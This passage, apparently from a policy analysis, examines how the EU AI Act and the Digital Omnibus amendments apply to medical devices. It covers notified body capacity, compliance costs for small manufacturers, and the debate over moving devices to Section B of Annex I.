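The Digital Omnibus also introduced a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law. But Article 28(8) allows this only if the product law provides for it, and the MDR's designation rules don't. Notified bodies for devices can still reuse documents from their MDR designation, and a body designated under both the MDR and IVDR needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

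Some countries have been slow to set up the authorities that handle these applications, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. The regular surveys of notified bodies count designations under the MDR and IVDR but not under the AI Act.

### Are there enough notified bodies?

Aboy and colleagues warned that notified bodies would need much more capacity under the AI Act. That warning rested partly on their mistake about Class I devices. Devices in Class IIa and above already needed a notified body before the AI Act, so the Act adds work to their assessments without adding many new clients. The warning about extra work and scarce AI expertise doesn't depend on Class I, but Aboy and colleagues estimated neither.

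When the paper came out, there were 50 notified bodies, 12 of them designated under the IVDR. The number has since grown. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 53 notified bodies for the Commission. At the end of February 2026, 52 were designated under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. Medtech Insight's *Hungary's New Designation Pushes EU Medical Device Notified Body Count To 50* put the 2017 total, under the older device directives, at 55, so the number has nearly returned to its 2017 level.

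Most bodies also have room for more work. In December 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of the 52 MDR bodies and 17 of the 19 IVDR bodies were taking new clients. By February 2026, only 30 of the 524 reasons MDR bodies had given for refusing applications were a lack of resources. Team-NB, the trade association for notified bodies, reports in its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) that its members received about 5,000 new MDR applications in 2025, down from about 6,400 in 2024. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* that notified bodies had reduced their staff because they had less work.

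Certification is still slow, however. Class IIa software needs a quality management certificate. Of the MDR bodies that have issued a new one, 62% typically take 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, and another 30% take 6 to 12 months. When a device also needs a product certificate, 51% of bodies take 13 to 18 months and 31% take 19 to 24.

Manufacturers may cause some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 MDR bodies said that more than half of submissions were complete, and 48 said that manufacturers asked to postpone sending their files. These figures come from the notified bodies, which have an interest in blaming their clients. Eglovitch (2026), in *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*, reported that the Commission adopted rules in May 2026 that set time limits for assessments and specify when those limits are paused.

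The current spare capacity may not last until the AI duties begin. Many older devices are still on sale under certificates from the directives that the MDR replaced. In December 2025, 22 of the 52 MDR notified bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with such certificates had finished moving their devices to the MDR. The transition period for most Class IIa devices ends on 31 December 2028, five months after the high-risk duties start. Notified bodies could therefore face a rush of applications for older devices just as they begin assessing AI.

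## How was the analysis received, and is the combined burden too heavy?

Aboy and colleagues expect small companies to struggle most with the combined duties. Some requirements in the MDR and the AI Act look alike but may mean different things, so each company has to work out where they differ. A large manufacturer has a regulatory department for this. A start-up usually doesn't, and would rather spend its money on engineering and product development. Much of the cost is also fixed, because a company must document its training data however many licences it sells.

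### What the cost evidence measures

Aboy and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Carl and Hochmann of how device companies were coping with the MDR. The companies complained of extra documentation, higher costs, unclear requirements and delays caused by a lack of notified bodies. Small and medium-sized companies were often "overwhelmed by the necessary additional expenditure", and Carl and Hochmann describe the MDR as a threat to their existence. Some companies dropped products, withdrew devices from the EU or couldn't launch new ones there. Aboy and colleagues give no sample size or percentages, so their readers can't tell how common these problems were.

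The survey covers the MDR and came out before the AI Act was final, so it can't show what the Act costs. It does suggest that many small device companies had little room for further costs.

The European Commission has since reached a similar conclusion about device law. Its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025), which covers the MDR and IVDR from April 2017 to the end of 2024, found that compliance costs were disproportionate and fell especially hard on small companies and makers of niche devices. It also found that the two laws had strengthened safety requirements and oversight. But the Commission had too little data to fully quantify the costs and benefits, so it is hard to say whether this heavy burden is excessive.

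The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), using figures from the trade association MedTech Europe, reports that Europe has over 38,000 manufacturers, 90% of them small or medium-sized. These companies make all kinds of medical technology, and most may never sell a product with AI. Deutsche Sozialversicherung (2026), which represents Germany's social insurers, objects that there are still no robust public data on product withdrawals, supply shortages or special national approvals. It wants legislators to weigh carefully whether the evidence justifies looser rules.

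None of these figures isolates the AI Act. The high-risk duties for devices don't start until August 2028, so no manufacturer has yet borne their full cost. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the closest thing to an official verdict, the European Union concedes that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected". But it blames late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, not the overlap between two laws that worries Aboy and colleagues. Better preparation could fix those delays, but it wouldn't reduce the overlap.

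The extra burden will also vary a lot. A company with an ordinary Class I app will usually have none, while one with Class IIa software will spend most of its extra effort on matters the MDR barely covers.

Some help for small companies is coming, including the simplified documentation form. The Commission has also proposed that notified bodies cut their fees by at least 50% for microenterprises and 25% for small companies, according to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, a summary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Aboy and colleagues wanted researchers to study whether regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision, would help. That research will have to wait, because the Omnibus gave member states until 2 August 2027 to set up the sandboxes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a further sandbox at EU level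 with priority access for small companies. It is only for AI supervised exclusively by the Commission's AI Office. That excludes AI in products covered by Annex I, so the sandbox will do little for device makers.

### Fixed rules and the British alternative

Aboy and colleagues also doubt that a fixed legal text can keep up with AI. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, didn't address generative AI, and negotiators had to add rules for it in 2023. Aboy and colleagues think it was lucky that the negotiations had lasted long enough to make this possible.

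The Act has turned out to be easier to change than this suggests. Legislators took about eight months to amend it, and they added a ban on apps that make fake nude images, which wasn't in the Commission's proposal. But most of the changes to the high-risk duties concern dates, definitions and paperwork, so they barely address whether the duties suit new kinds of medical AI. Frequent amendment also makes planning harder, since a company that had budgeted around August 2027 had to revise its plans.

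The duties are fairly general. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't prescribe a technique or a score. This should help the text stay relevant, but it leaves small companies dependent on standards and guidance to learn what is good enough.

The British government relies instead on existing regulators, which it asked to issue guidance in phases on five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability and governance, and contestability. It argued in 2023 that "rigid and onerous" legislation could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. This approach is attractive for medicine because the device regulator knows the products and can revise its guidance without waiting for new legislation.

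The contrast is smaller for medical devices than for AI in general. British device law is still binding, so promising to follow five principles isn't enough to sell diagnostic AI in Britain. A British company that exports to the EU must also comply with the AI Act.

### Could compliance pay?

Aboy and colleagues suggest that compliance could give companies a "significant competitive advantage" if it makes hospitals, health professionals and consumers more willing to trust and use their products.

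They qualify this by citing Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who criticise the Act for treating AI as trustworthy when its risks are merely acceptable. A CE mark doesn't show whether the software finds more fractures in practice, which a radiologist may want to know. Every rival selling similar software in the EU will eventually need the same mark, so the advantage would be mainly over companies that comply late, or in countries where buyers value European approval. Aboy and colleagues offer no evidence that hospitals choose or pay more for compliant AI.

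### The interview and three parallel analyses

Minssen was gloomier about the Act in his interview with Busch in November 2024. He compared the rules to a jungle and said the EU risked overregulating some areas without having the capacity to apply the law properly. He thought the greatest challenge was applying the Act across member states, because their authorities might interpret the same requirement differently. He also mentioned a *NEJM AI* article in which he and his co-authors noted that the Act allows for new guidance, updates by the Commission and more adaptive forms of regulation. That is a fairer account of the Act than the "static regulatory approach" described in the *npj Digital Medicine* article, although Minssen doubted that authorities had the capacity to use these options.

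The interview article also includes the mistaken claim that makers of AI diagnostic tools must routinely update their algorithms, which could worry a small developer. The Act requires them to monitor their products and correct any that don't comply, but it doesn't require regular updates. An unplanned update could even require a new conformity assessment.

Gilbert (2024) examined the same questions in *The EU passes the AI Act*, published in the same journal in May 2024. Gilbert agreed that the Act's effect on digital medicine was unclear and that earlier EU laws had supported medical innovation poorly, but considered a horizontal law "essential" because AI crosses the boundaries between sectors. For instance, data from a smartwatch sold for fitness may feed into medical software, and AI in a device may adjust a patient's drugs. Device law alone can't cover all of this. This reasoning is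 a good answer to the complaint that a general AI law doesn't belong in a sector with its own rules, but it doesn't show that a device manufacturer needs to follow two sets of procedures. Gilbert thought the Act could work, but only if the authorities were flexible and dealt with problems quickly.

*Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare*, by Busch, Kather and colleagues (2024), appeared in the journal on 12 August, 25 days before the article by Aboy and colleagues. (The lead author is Felix Busch, a researcher in Munich, not Morten Busch, who interviewed Minssen.) Busch and colleagues use the Act's final article numbers and correctly say that high-risk status depends on third-party assessment, though they overlook the few Class I devices that need it. A better reading of the classification rule was therefore already in print when Aboy and colleagues published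 theirs. Both analyses came before the article by Aboy and colleagues, so neither is a response to it.

Concern about overlapping laws is widespread among academics. In *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) searched four databases and narrowed 4,110 records to 70 studies published between 2018 and 2025. They extracted 261 challenges and 113 recommendations. Sixty-two of the 70 studies reported problems with the regulatory framework, more than for any other subject. These problems included differences between the MDR and the AI Act on risk management and monitoring after sale, a lack of harmonised standards, and legislation that changes too slowly to keep up with the technology. Some companies were using FDA guidance to work out how to follow the European procedures.

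This supports Aboy and colleagues' account of what the problems are, but not of how large they are. Semedo and colleagues counted how often researchers raised a problem, and many papers can repeat the same worry without anyone measuring it. Nearly 89% of the studies had an author at a university, so the count also reflects academic opinion more than the experience of manufacturers. A minority of the studies complained that the EU regulates some matters too little, such as AI companies' access to clinical information.

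### How devices stayed under the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have delayed the high-risk duties until the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Companies would then have had up to six or twelve months to comply, depending on the type of system. Device manufacturers would still have had to follow the AI Act directly.

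A month later, the European Commission proposed a much more radical change for devices. Its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (COM(2025) 1023, 16 December 2025) would mainly reform the MDR and IVDR, but it would also move both laws from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The high-risk duties would then no longer apply directly to medical devices. Gleiss Lutz welcomed the idea but called it a surprise, given how much work had gone into fitting the two sets of rules together.

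Parliament went further in its March 2026 position on the Omnibus and wanted to move all the product laws in Section A, including the MDR and IVDR, to Section B. The Council supported this approach for machinery in its own position that month. Both rejected the Commission's flexible start date in favor of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas.

In the early hours of 7 May 2026, negotiators reached a deal that moved machinery to Section B and kept medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany, and says the Council's position prevailed on devices. The final regulation is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July.

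For devices, the deal moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The earlier of these dates is easily confused with 2 August 2026, the original date for most of the Act, including the high-risk uses in Annex III. Before the deal became law, MedTech Europe warned in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the original high-risk duties would apply if legislators missed the 2026 deadline, but most medical devices had until August 2027.

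The Omnibus also clarifies the exemption in Article 111 for devices already on the market. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold or supplied even one unit of a model before August 2028, later units of the same design are exempt too. This could be valuable for a pump that stays the same for ten years, but less so for a software company that expects to redesign its model every year or two. It also gives manufacturers a reason to put off improvements.

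### The power to remove duplicate duties

Devices stayed in Section A, but the legislators added a compromise in Article 2(13). It allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where a product law in Section A already gives equal or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI systems and duties are affected, and under what conditions.

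It must do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission writes and that Parliament or the Council can block. (Gleiss Lutz, summarising the May deal, refers to implementing acts, which follow a different procedure, but the enacted text says delegated acts.)

The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Relief probably makes the most sense for parts of the rules on risk management and quality systems, where the MDR already has extensive requirements. It makes little sense for Article 10, because the MDR has no detailed rules on training data. The power doesn't cover Article 43, on conformity assessment, or Article 72, on monitoring after sale. A notified body would therefore still check the AI even under a generous delegated act, though perhaps against fewer requirements.

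The legislators don't seem to have settled how much the AI Act duplicates product law. In one part of the preamble they say the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, but elsewhere they justify Article 2(13) partly as a way to minimise duplication. If the Commission took the first statement literally, it could remove very little.

Aboy and colleagues had asked for authorities to monitor and address conflicts between the two sets of rules before they discouraged innovation. Article 2(13) is the kind of tool they wanted, but manufacturers may have only a year between the delegated acts and when the duties start.

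### Should devices move to Section B?

The argument continued after the May deal because COM(2025) 1023, a separate proposal, could still move devices to Section B. MedTech Europe calls the reform of device law "the critical vehicle" for the concerns the Omnibus left unresolved. It argues that the MDR and IVDR are already rigorous, and that parallel duties add paperwork and delay new technology without making patients safer. It wants manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law, with a single conformity assessment.

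Other business groups broadly agree. Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, supports Section B as a way to avoid double regulation. The German device makers' association BVMed wants additional requirements from general EU laws written into the MDR. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK, 2026) also complain of overlapping rules for software.

The AI Act already provides for a single assessment, a single technical file and a combined quality system, so the part of this complaint that calls for a move to Section B to get them is weak. A stronger argument for the move is that one law, with one set of definitions and one group of authorities, would be easier to follow than two that change separately.

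The main opposition comes from Germany's TÜV association (TÜV-Verband), whose members include testing companies. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), issued in September as EU health ministers met, TÜV-Verband warned against using the device reform to take medical products out of the AI Act. It has since argued that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both sides have a financial interest, since testing companies earn money from such checks and manufacturers save money without them.

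A better reason for caution comes from the Omnibus itself, in which the European Union lists risks that the AI Act specifically addresses, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, lack of transparency and attacks on the model. Patients would lose protection if devices left Section A before device law covered these risks properly.

Whether that happens depends on what replaces the AI Act's duties. When legislators moved machinery to Section B, they required the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, in time to apply by 2 August 2028. The proposal for devices is looser. According to Gleiss Lutz, it would require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when adopting further rules under the MDR. MedTech Europe says that safeguards such as human oversight, data governance and logging would remain under Parliament's March position. That claim would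 be much more convincing with a firm deadline like the one for machinery.

Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. The health committee has adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's proposal but makes some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. After the committee's decision, TÜV-Verband criticised exemptions from the AI Act, among other things, which suggests that the committee still wants to reduce how far the Act applies to devices. Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before anything changes, and it was the Council that kept devices in Section A in May.
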